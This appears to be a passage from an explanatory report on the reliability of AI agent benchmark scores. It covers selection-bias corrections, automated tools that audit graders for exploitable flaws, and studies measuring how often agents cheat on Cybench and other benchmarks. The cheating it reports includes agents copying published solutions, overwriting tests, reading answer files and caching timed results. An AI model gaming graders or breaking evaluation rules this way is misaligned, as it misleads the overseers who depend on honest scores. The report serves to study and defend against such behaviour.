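where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. G is the luck that all k leads have in common, which consists of F's contribution minus the rival's own luck, and its variance is 1 + r − 2b. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent. Φ((m − G)/√(1 − r)) is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the chance that all of them do. Subtracting from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m, and E averages this over the possible values of G.

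A lead passes the test if luck would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. The sensitivity curve plots the largest number of variants, k, at which the lead still passes against the lowest correlation between variants that the reader is willing to assume. In Yang and Chen's example, the lead would pass if the developer had tried up to 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not pass with 27 variants at that correlation. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried.

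The invented benchmark shows what this means in points. If two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. Multiplying the paper's thresholds by 5 gives the smallest convincing lead:

| Variants tried | Lead needed if r = 0.5 | if r = 0.7 | if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 points | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
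| 27 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 |

The rival's 6-point lead over the invented team fails even if the rival's developer tried only one variant, so hidden selection does not change the verdict. Nearly all the leads that Yang and Chen audited on a public leaderboard failed in the same way. A 12-point lead, however, would survive eight hidden variants at a correlation of 0.5, somewhere between 10 and 27 at 0.7, and more than 100 at 0.9.

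The correlation matters so much because the more similar the variants are, the less luck can raise the best score. At the extreme, 27 identical copies with identical luck would all get the same score, and picking the best would gain nothing. Yang and Chen convert correlated variants into an equivalent number of independent tries. They use 27 as a reference because Meta privately tested that many variants before one release, although on a different platform. With b at 0.5, 27 variants require the same threshold as about 19 independent tries if r is 0.42, 14 if r is 0.56 and 5 if r is 0.86.

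The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average can hide an outlier. If a developer tests 20 near-copies and one quite different agent, the average correlation is high, but the different agent still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score. A reader unwilling to assume any correlation can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tries and is valid however the variants are related. For 27 variants on the invented benchmark, it requires a lead of 14.5 points.

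Passing the test shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, but not necessarily the submitted one. The estimates of b and the standard error used in the test also come from the winner's own results, which selection may have distorted. Yang and Chen calculated a stricter curve that allows for this. With that curve, the number of variants at a correlation of 0.56 fell from 17 to 8 for the top entry on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models.

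### Which correlation to use

Outsiders cannot measure the correlation among variants they have never seen, so they have to estimate it from similar systems. Yang and Chen found that the lowest correlation within each of 12 families of related public models ranged from 0.565 to 0.792, but private variants could be less alike.

It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. When they pooled all the questions and compared which ones each variant got right, the typical correlation was about 0.90. But they wanted to study the plain average of the two percentages, as on a leaderboard that gives each test equal weight, and the correlation for that score was 0.46.

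The difference arises because a percentage based on fewer questions is noisier. GSM8K supplied less than 9% of the questions but 91% of the variance in the average score, and the variants also disagreed more on it. Choosing the top-ranked variant favors one that was lucky on the score used for ranking, so the relevant correlation is the one for that score. With ten variants and a standard error of 5 points, using 0.90 would give an expected overstatement of 2.4 points instead of the correct 5.7.

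The answer changes again if the test could have covered different subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. It rose because a variant's luck then depended mostly on which subjects were drawn, which affected all five variants alike. The lower figure applies to new questions on the same subjects, and the higher figure applies to new subjects. The same choice arises for coding benchmarks, because their tasks often come in groups from the same software project.

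How a developer makes its variants also affects how strongly their scores correlate. Across six groups that Yang and Chen trained, variants fine-tuned on example answers had typical score correlations between 0.42 and 0.58. Training on preferences between answers changed the model less, and those variants had a typical correlation of 0.81.

All these figures come from models answering questions and may be too high for agents because of the luck within each trial. To use sensitivity curves for agents, the operators of a leaderboard could measure the correlation by running a few public agents several times, with several versions of their scaffolds.

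### Separating the choice from the score

A team that still has all its variants can do better than guess at the effect of selection. The winner's curse arises because the same results both choose the winner and supply its score, so the team can use some tasks for choosing and others for scoring. Zhang and colleagues developed a version of this approach called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN). It works as follows:

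1. The team finishes its search and freezes a shortlist of variants.
2. It runs every variant on the shortlist on a separate pool of tasks that played no part in the search.
3. It splits the pool at random into two halves and scores the variants on one half. Each variant gets a weight that increases with its score.
4. It scores the variants on the other half and takes the weighted average of those scores.
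5. It repeats the split, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. It estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, a method that simulates how the result would vary with a different sample of tasks.

The bootstrap gives each task a random multiplier and recalculates the result thousands of times. A task can change the weights when it falls in the choosing half and the scores when it falls in the other half. SIREN calculates each task's combined effect once, so the team does not have to repeat the search or rerun the agents.

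Zhang and colleagues use weights rather than a strict choice, even though a team normally deploys only its best variant. A strict choice is unstable when two variants are nearly equal, because a few tasks can change the winner, and the bootstrap does not account for this abrupt change. In their simulations, 95% intervals based on a strict choice contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for intervals based on weights.

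The tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two automatic methods, random search and a tool called DSPy, looked for good prompts for 11 models under four budgets. The table compares three ways of reporting the result with a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule. Each figure is an average over the 44 combinations of model and budget.

| Questions and search method | Best score on all the data | Strict choice on one half, score on the other, repeated | SIREN |
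|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Reporting the best score therefore gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average, but most of that gap is probably not due to the winner's curse. In these experiments, a variant's weight was proportional to eˣ, where x is its score as a fraction. A variant that scored 40% received only about 10% more weight than one that scored 30%, so SIREN's result was close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best variant should beat that average even without luck. The middle column also supports this explanation. Its results are well above the reference in three of the four rows, even though using different questions for choosing and scoring removes the winner's curse.

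Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the performance its own rule would achieve on fresh questions. The average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. In 165 of 176 cases, both methods correctly identified whether the search had improved on the default prompt. These experiments therefore do not show that SIREN is more accurate. The winner's curse was small here, as expected with more than 1,100 questions in each pool and only six or ten prompts on each shortlist. A benchmark of 100 tasks would have a standard error more than three times as large.

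A team that intends to deploy its best variant should make the weights much steeper or select only the top-scoring variant. Otherwise, it will report the performance of something it does not plan to use. The simulations used steeper weights, with a ten-point advantage multiplying a variant's weight by 2.7, and the intervals remained reliable.

SIREN would be expensive for the invented team. If it set aside 40 tasks for the search and 60 for reporting, running ten variants on the 60 would take 600 trials and cost $1,104 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price per trial. Even then, a single variant's score on 60 tasks would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. A cheaper option is to choose the winner on the original tasks and run only that variant on new ones. The new score needs no correction as long as the team publishes it whatever it turns out to be.

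### What a correction cannot repair

Neither method can reconstruct a search that a team has not disclosed. SIREN needs every variant on the shortlist, so an outsider with one published score cannot use it. A sensitivity curve needs only the published results, but readers must still decide whether 17 hidden variants is a reassuring number, which it is not if a developer can generate 100 prompts in an afternoon.

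A leaderboard could reduce the guesswork by asking each developer how many variants it tried. Yang and Chen point out that a declared number proves little without a record showing that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. Developers would also have a reason to declare too few, since a lower number makes their lead look stronger. Assuming a high number for everyone would avoid this but would be unfair to a team that tried only one. The automatic run list described earlier would give such a team evidence for its low number. If the leaderboard also had every variant's task results, it could measure the correlations between them and would often need a smaller correction.

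Developers rarely fix their variants in advance. They run an agent, read its failures, change the scaffold and run it again. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover variants made this way. Suppose a developer notices that its agent failed three tasks because it looked for files in the wrong folder, and adds a hint to the prompt. The next variant passes those tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to others. Counting this variant as one more try understates the problem, because the developer designed it to fit the tasks instead of drawing it blindly from a set.

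SIREN allows this kind of development on the tasks set aside for the search, as long as the tasks used for reporting are fresh. A developer who sees a disappointing result and goes back to improve the agent needs new reporting tasks, because the old ones are no longer fresh. Fresh tasks are hard to find on a public benchmark, where every developer has already used the tasks many times.

Corrections for selection also assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. Suppose one variant gives up quickly and so passes the four tasks in the invented benchmark that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Its advantage is repeatable under that grader, so a large enough benchmark would confirm it. Searching can make the problem worse, since a team that tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer is more likely to keep one that exploits a fault. Fresh tasks would not reveal the fault if the same grader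 scored them.

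## The case for audits by outsiders and by automated tools

The people who built a grader are badly placed to find its faults. Before release, they usually check that the reference solution passes and that ordinary agents get plausible scores. Both checks test whether the benchmark works as intended. An auditor looks for failures, such as a grader that rejects a correct answer or passes an agent that has done no work.

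Builders can also miss faults because of what they already know. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, trace many faults to solution fixation, which means becoming attached to one's own way of solving a problem. Someone who has just written a reference solution finds its choices obvious and forgets to put them in the instructions. The creators of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, reviewed it several times with the help of nine subject experts. Tu and colleagues then found 12 more faults, and the creators confirmed all of them. The instructions for one task named the wrong data file. Another task asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader checked for their ordinary names.

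Outside auditors have an incentive to report many faults, since a paper that reports hundreds attracts more attention than one that reports three. It therefore matters who confirmed the faults and how. Manual audits are also slow, and every new benchmark or revision needs another. Three tools that appeared in April and May 2026 use language models for most of the reading.

| Tool | What it looks for | What it reads | Coverage | Confirmation |
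|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | ways to score without doing the task | the benchmark's code and set-up | 10 agent benchmarks with 8,614 tasks | exploits that ran in the official harness |
| BenchGuard | contradictions between the parts of a task | instructions, reference solution, grader and environment | 152 tasks from two scientific benchmarks; a preliminary audit of a third | one benchmark's creators; experts' separate revisions of the other |
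| Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) | tasks that are unclear, unworkable or wrongly graded | task files and sometimes agents' logs | 168 benchmarks with 34,285 audited tasks, many of them for models without tools | maintainers' own repairs; manual review of samples |

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, approach a benchmark as a security tester approaches a computer system. They studied past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

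- the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter what the grader relies on
- the answers are within the agent's reach
- the grader runs text from the agent as if it were code
- a model that acts as the grader can mistake the agent's answer for instructions
- text matching is too loose
- the scoring rules give credit without checking the work
- the grader trusts results that the agent could have written
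- the agent has permissions that the task does not require

BenchJack is a coding agent with instructions for finding such flaws. It first maps how an evaluation starts, where grading happens and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw, using conventional programs that scan code for risky patterns to help, and records the location, severity and reach of each flaw it finds. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit. The exploit must use the official harness and a default or minimal agent, and it may rely only on information and actions available to a real agent during the test.

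BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. It scored lower on AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, but still passed everything in the database part. In six of the ten, the main flaw was a shared environment, a grader that relied on output the agent could alter, or both.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. A near-perfect score for no work strongly confirms the flaws that produced it, but the evidence for the other flaws is weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that some flaws only make others easier to exploit and may be harmless alone, such as internet access when nothing useful is online. The total is therefore not a count of ways to cheat. One flaw that affects every task also puts a benchmark's results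 at more risk than 30 flaws that affect one task each.

### What the repairs achieved

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round of repairs, it could still get false passes on 6% of the tasks in WebArena, 8% in OSWorld, 23% in SWE-bench Pro, 80% in SWE-bench Verified and 95% in Terminal-Bench.

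The first round had cut the exploitable share by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues continued with these for up to three rounds. The share fell below 10% in all four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but that doesn't prove that none exist. The results also can't be extended to the other six benchmarks, because these four had already responded well to the first round.

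Repairs tended to hold when a separate process or machine produced the evidence that the grader reads, so the agent could not alter it. When the agent and grader shared an environment, each repair added another rule for the agent to work around. Separating them is easy when a team first designs a benchmark, but doing so later amounts to building a new one.

A repaired benchmark can have a low exploit rate and still be unfair, since a grader that rejected everything would have a rate of zero. One early repair to OSWorld stopped agents from immediately reporting that a task was impossible, which would penalise an honest agent that saw the problem at once. A team should rerun the reference solutions and some honest trials after every repair.

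### An exploitable benchmark is not an exploited one

None of this shows that anyone cheated to get a published score. Wang and colleagues state that they have not shown leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack could be used to study the source code solely to find ways to raise the score, whereas an agent under test has a task to do and a limited budget.

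The published scores are some evidence against wholesale exploitation. An agent that used BenchJack's method throughout SWE-bench Verified would have scored close to 100%, but the leaders in Xu and colleagues' analysis scored 79.2%. An agent could still have cheated on some of the tasks, and the only way to find out would be to read its logs. Anyone reading them can use the audit to learn what to look for.

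Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use BenchJack to cheat on public leaderboards, or even to attack the computers that run them. Software security researchers customarily handle this problem by telling the maintainers about a flaw first and publishing the details once they have had time to fix it.

### How BenchGuard compares the parts of a task

BenchGuard needs no exploit to look for faults in a task. It gives a model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and has the model check each against the others. The model then merges findings that a single repair would resolve. Each finding comes with the relevant lines of text or code, a severity and a confidence between 0 and 1, and BenchGuard discards findings with a confidence below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidences are not reliable probabilities and that experts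 still have to judge the findings.

BenchGuard's own audits produced the list of 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, so the list cannot be used to measure what share of the benchmark's faults BenchGuard finds. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer test because experts had separately re-examined 50 of its tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 distinct issues. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five models and found 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), counting an issue as found if any of the models identified it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%).

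BenchGuard also found problems that the experts had missed. One reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged it. In another task, the grader appears to remove the minus sign from negative answers.

Correcting real faults does not always change scores much. The ScienceAgentBench team later released a corrected version that drew on BenchGuard's findings. In five reported comparisons, all with fairly small Qwen models, score changes ranged from a 1.9-point drop to a 2.0-point gain.

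A broader trial on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch, produced 114 likely findings in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers had confirmed only some of them, so Tu and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### How ABA covers 168 benchmarks

ABA starts from little more than a benchmark's name and web address. One agent downloads the files and describes every task in a common format. A second agent judges whether at least three of five experienced developers would pass the tests given only the instructions. Difficulty alone does not count as a fault. A fault is major if no amount of expertise could make up for it, and minor if a competent person could get past it with some effort. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to make an emulator accept keyboard input from another program, but the test looks for a connection at a specific file path that the instructions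 do not give.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* applied ABA to benchmarks from recent model announcements and from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Working from task files alone, the tool found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults affected 14.1% of coding tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% of safety tasks.

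The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, who had not seen ABA's results, had proposed repairs for 21 issues that could mislead an agent. ABA, which in this case could also read agents' logs, identified 14 of them exactly and three more in part. Reviewers also checked 56 of ABA's major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% held for all of ABA's major findings, the share of tasks with major faults would drop from 25.7% to about 19%, not counting any faults that ABA missed.

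### Dropping flagged tasks selectively

A list of faulty tasks also gives a team a way to raise its score. The invented team's fault notice listed 15 such tasks, of which its agent had failed six. If the team drops only those six, its score rises from 50% to 50 of 94, or 53.2%, and it can point to a fault in every task it removed. If it drops all 15, its score falls to 41 of 85, or 48.2%.

Even a rule that treats every agent alike leaves room for choice. ABA's developers recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard under two exclusion rules, and an agent called Warp moved in opposite directions:

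| Tasks left out | Warp's score | Warp's rank |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.6% | 11th |
| those with major faults | 79.7% | 15th |
| those with major or minor faults | 88.3% | 4th |

Warp's developer could truthfully say that Warp ranked fourth, while a rival could cite its rank as fifteenth and also be correct. The difference is smaller than the ranks suggest, because only 0.8 points separated fourth place from fifteenth under the broader rule. Scores near the top rose by about five points under the narrower rule and about 12 under the broader one. As with the airline tasks in τ-bench, the rise alone does not prove that the omitted tasks were broken.

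*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* proposes publishing every finding with its evidence, so that anyone can contest it, and reporting results under stated exclusion rules instead of on one "cleaned" leaderboard.

A team that registers its exclusion rule in advance should also name the auditor in the plan. The five models that audited BIXBench produced between 43 and 114 findings on the same 50 tasks, so a team that tried several models could keep whichever list of findings favored its agent.

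### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

An auditor can examine a published score only if the evaluator kept the right records. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), gives guidance on recording changes to a set-up and also covers the rest of the evaluation. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

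| Subject | What evaluators should record or report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | what the test measures, what it leaves out, and why this benchmark suits the purpose |
| Settings | those tried and discarded; reasons for the final choice; reasoning effort; whether the model's safeguards were on |
| Runs | full logs of the model and of any model that graded it; model version and provider; exact version of the code; whether each run was for debugging, development or the final result |
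| Results | statistical uncertainty; how repeated tries become one score; any sign that the model recognised the test |
| Checks | agreement between automatic and human grading; searches of the logs for cheating, refusals and other failures |

The network based its document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US standards agency. It takes three aims for test design from the draft: results that allow fair comparison, conditions close to real use, and a reasonable cost. It also refers readers to the draft for advice on settings, evaluation code and matters specific to agents, such as reliability, scaffolds and isolating the test environment.

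This guidance has two limitations for a sceptical outsider. Evaluators who follow it will keep full logs, but nobody else can check these until they are released. The network also recommends adjusting the set-up on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest. That guards against the winner's curse but leaves few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. The invented benchmark might have 25 left, which would double the standard error to 10 points. The network acknowledges that the number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages.

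### False alarms, missed faults and cost

The BIXBench audit shows how many false alarms a person may have to sort through. The five models produced 383 findings, including repeats, and 272 of them did not even partly match any of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 and judged that 24 pointed to five probable faults the experts had missed. The other 248, or 65% of all findings, were mostly small clarifications, objections to defensible scientific choices, or complaints about grading with no demonstrated harm. The review took less than an hour because each finding cites its evidence.

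Missed faults are harder to measure, but three benchmarks that ABA examined from task files alone have also had other audits:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major faults (ABA) | Only minor faults (ABA) | Faulty tasks in another audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 36 | at least 82 (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 142 | about 30%, or 220 (OpenAI) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 | 19 | 28 (Buchanan and colleagues) |

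The audits used different definitions, and similar totals may cover different tasks. Even so, ABA's major faults alone would make these benchmarks look much cleaner than the other auditors found them. Reading logs narrows the gap. Across eight benchmarks, it raised the share of tasks found to have major faults by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Only about half of the major issues that ABA found with logs had also been rated major without them. A clean report based on task files alone is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

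More evidence does not always help. When BenchGuard could also read agents' programs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench faults, up from 10. But on BIXBench, where the added evidence was only summaries of agents' work, it found 8 of the 24 issues, down from 13.

The tools are cheap to run, although Wang and colleagues warn that BenchJack can become expensive on large benchmarks. ABA costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. BenchGuard's five-model audit of BIXBench cost $14.38, or $0.29 per task. An average agent trial on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84, so auditing a benchmark can cost less than running one agent on it once.

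Checking the findings takes more work. ABA flagged 8,819 tasks as having major faults. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, the review would take almost 1,500 hours. ABA's developers reviewed small samples instead, so most entries in their public list are still one model's unchecked output.

### Auditors that also appear in the rankings

Auditing models often belong to the same families as the models being ranked. ABA ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and BenchJack's experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code. Such an auditor could unintentionally favour models from its own family. If Claude models tend to read an ambiguous instruction in one way, a Claude auditor may read it the same way and flag the tasks where that reading leads to failure. Leaving those tasks out would then help Claude models most.

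Auditors from different model families report different faults. On BIXBench, only GPT-5.4 reported graders that were tied too closely to one method of solving the task, while the two Claude models reported the most problems with randomness.

No test for this kind of favouritism seems to have been published, but ABA's recalculated leaderboards allow a rough one. Four of the top entries for SWE-bench Verified used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. When the major faults ABA had found were left out, the two Claude entries gained 4.4 and 5.0 points, a MiniMax entry gained 4.6 and a Gemini entry gained 5.2. When minor faults were left out too, the Claude entries gained slightly less than the other two. On Terminal-Bench 2, with only major faults left out, Claude gained one or two points more than a rival model in two scaffolds. In a third, it gained the same as GPT-5.4 and less than Gemini. These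 results show no consistent sign of favouritism, but they cover too few entries to reveal a small bias.

Using auditing models from several families would make a shared bias less likely, but requiring them to agree would miss more faults. Five models together found 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues; only 11 of those were found by three or more models. A better approach is to pool everything the models flag and have human experts, who aren't told which agents passed the tasks, decide which faults are real.

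## How far cheating and faulty grading move scores

Paying experts to look for faults is hard to justify if those faults rarely change scores. BenchJack's near-perfect scores show how much an attacker could gain, but only ordinary trials can show how much agents gain in practice. Three teams have looked for cheating in ordinary trials of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent must break into a program or decode a file to find a secret string called the flag. Many competitors have published their solutions online. Cybench was the only one of the ten benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' checklist audit that lost no marks for validity, yet the three estimates of cheating on it range from 0.3% to 37.1%.

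### Three audits of Cybench

The lowest estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI searched its old logs with a language-model tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, the agent passed by cheating in 0.3% of all logs. CAISI reports four such trials, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which implies a total of about 1,300 logs. In one of the four trials, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and searched the text for the flag. Hamin and Edelman present the 0.3% as a lower bound because the tool may have missed some cases.

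The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues (April 2026), looked only at successful trials and found cheating by four models in 16 of 464, or 3.4%. The agents had looked up published solutions or overwritten tests.

The highest estimate is from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven providers on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts, producing 1,518 logs. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

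A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge read every log, and a program searched for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that named the competition. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case, and a person settled any remaining disagreement. The team excluded 23 logs because Grok 4.20 had ended its trials under the standard prompt without doing anything.

Under the baseline prompt, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% if cheated passes count as failures. Dreadnode sells security services, including the platform on which it ran these tests, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result. Its publicity also overstates the results. Despite the paper's title, DeepSeek-R1-0528 did not cheat under any prompt. Kouremetis's blog summary (2026), which has the same title, reports that anti-cheating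 prompts backfired on four models, whereas the paper treats such increases as noise. But the paper gives the counts for every model, so readers can do their own analysis.

### Why the estimates differ

Different denominators explain only a little of the gap. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 baseline logs, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. CAISI's four cases would make up 37.1% of its passes only if just 11 of its roughly 1,300 logs were passes.

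Failed attempts to cheat don't explain the gap either. Kouremetis and colleagues mention these attempts as one reason for their higher rates, but their 37.1% figure covers only passes. Failed attempts count towards a separate figure, the 33.0% of baseline trials in which an agent cheated or tried to. CAISI also saw many failed attempts. Every model in its analysis of guessing tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

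Which models were tested may matter a great deal. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both the CAISI and Dreadnode audits, and neither found it cheating successfully. CAISI's other models were older than Dreadnode's, and the two that cheated successfully were among its newest. Greater ability alone does not explain this, however, because Kouremetis and colleagues found no relationship between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat.

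Results from UK AISI make it possible to compare the same models under different conditions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model. Three of the models were also in Dreadnode's study:

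| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Each Dreadnode figure comes from 23 trials, so a single trial changes it by 4.3 percentage points. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7's rate varied tenfold with the prompt alone, and all three models tried to cheat much less often under AISI's rules than under Dreadnode's baseline.

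Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. That cannot explain CAISI's low figure because, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench prompts did not tell models they couldn't look up flags or solutions.

Easier access to the web is a more likely explanation. Dreadnode gave its agents tools to search the web and read pages, and 161 of the 167 baseline trials with cheating involved web searches. CAISI's agents reached published solutions through the command line and Python, which takes more initiative. But neither team ran the same models with and without search tools, so how much of the gap this explains is unknown.

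The definitions also differ. CAISI counted a trial only if the agent passed because it had cheated. The Meerkat study counted only searches that had led to a published solution, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Dreadnode counted any pass whose log showed cheating. A search that named the challenge was enough, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the task itself. Dreadnode's 37.1% is therefore the share of passes in which the agent looked for a shortcut, which may be much larger than the share that depended on one. It is also debatable whether an agent with a search tool and no rule against using it has cheated at all, since AISI's definition requires the action to be outside the task's scope or against its rules.

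### What happened when cheating was forbidden

The pass rates for Dreadnode's other two prompts, which can be calculated from the published counts, help show how many of the 78 cheated passes depended on cheating.

| Prompt | Trials | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 132 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 174 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
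| Severe | 506 | 174 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Cheating probably added less than 15 points to the baseline score, because preventing most of it did not lower the pass rate by that much. Under the standard prompt, cheated passes fell by more than half, but the pass rate hardly changed because clean passes replaced them. Under the severe prompt, the pass rate fell by 4.9 points, or by 7.1 if the 11 remaining cheated passes count as failures. This suggests that cheating raised the average score by roughly five to seven points, although chance alone could move the difference by about four points either way.

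Some of the paper's striking figures shrink in the same way. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's baseline score as inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were clean. With the standard prompt, it had nine clean passes, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight to 20. Both models seem to have cheated on many tasks they could do honestly.

This estimate has its own weaknesses. The severe prompt may have discouraged legitimate research as well as cheating, since Claude Opus 4.8 had only 14 passes under it. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 trials to 25, but trials in which the agent looked for the flag in the test's own files, which may be easier to miss, rose from 15 to 20. Forbidding cheating can also have a larger effect on other benchmarks. Kouremetis and colleagues report that an instruction not to cheat reduced the pass rate by 29% on CTFusion, another benchmark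 of hacking challenges. A reduction of that size would take 12 points off Dreadnode's baseline score.

### HackDetect: from an exposed answer to a misleading score

A cheating audit can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking whether the shortcut contributed to the graded work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, present a procedure for this called HackDetect. It establishes three things in order:

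1. The benchmark exposed something that could raise the score, such as a published answer, a hidden test file or a way to alter the grading.
2. The agent used it.
3. The grader gave credit for the result.

A program first picks out suspicious events from the log. A language model then examines each event alongside the task's rules, the submitted work and the grader's record, and must cite evidence for each step. Giving full marks to an empty submission counts as a problem even though the agent did nothing dishonest, but opening a hidden file without using it does not.

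The approach can also catch shortcuts that look like ordinary programming. One benchmark timed code after a warm-up run on the same inputs. The agent's code stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured how fast it could look them up. Storing results is normally good practice, but here it was cheating because the test reused the same inputs.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found misleading or otherwise unsupported scores in 431 of them, or 18.1%. These were far from evenly spread:

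| Group of logs | Logs | Positive findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five samples chosen because they looked suspicious | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| All others | 1,377 | 21 | 1.5% |

Frontier Science asks agents to work out scientific results, and in most of its positive cases the agent found the source paper and copied from it. All 494 of its logs were passes, selected from 960 trials, so the 67.0% is a share of passes, like Dreadnode's 37.1%. The 1.5% for the last group is evidence that cheating is rare on many benchmarks, but the first two rows show that it can dominate the results on others.

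HackDetect is fairly accurate on the cases that people have checked. It flagged 31 of 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science logs, and 29 of those 31 were genuine cases of copying from the source. It missed nine other cases of copying. On a sample from another benchmark, its results matched all 21 human labels.

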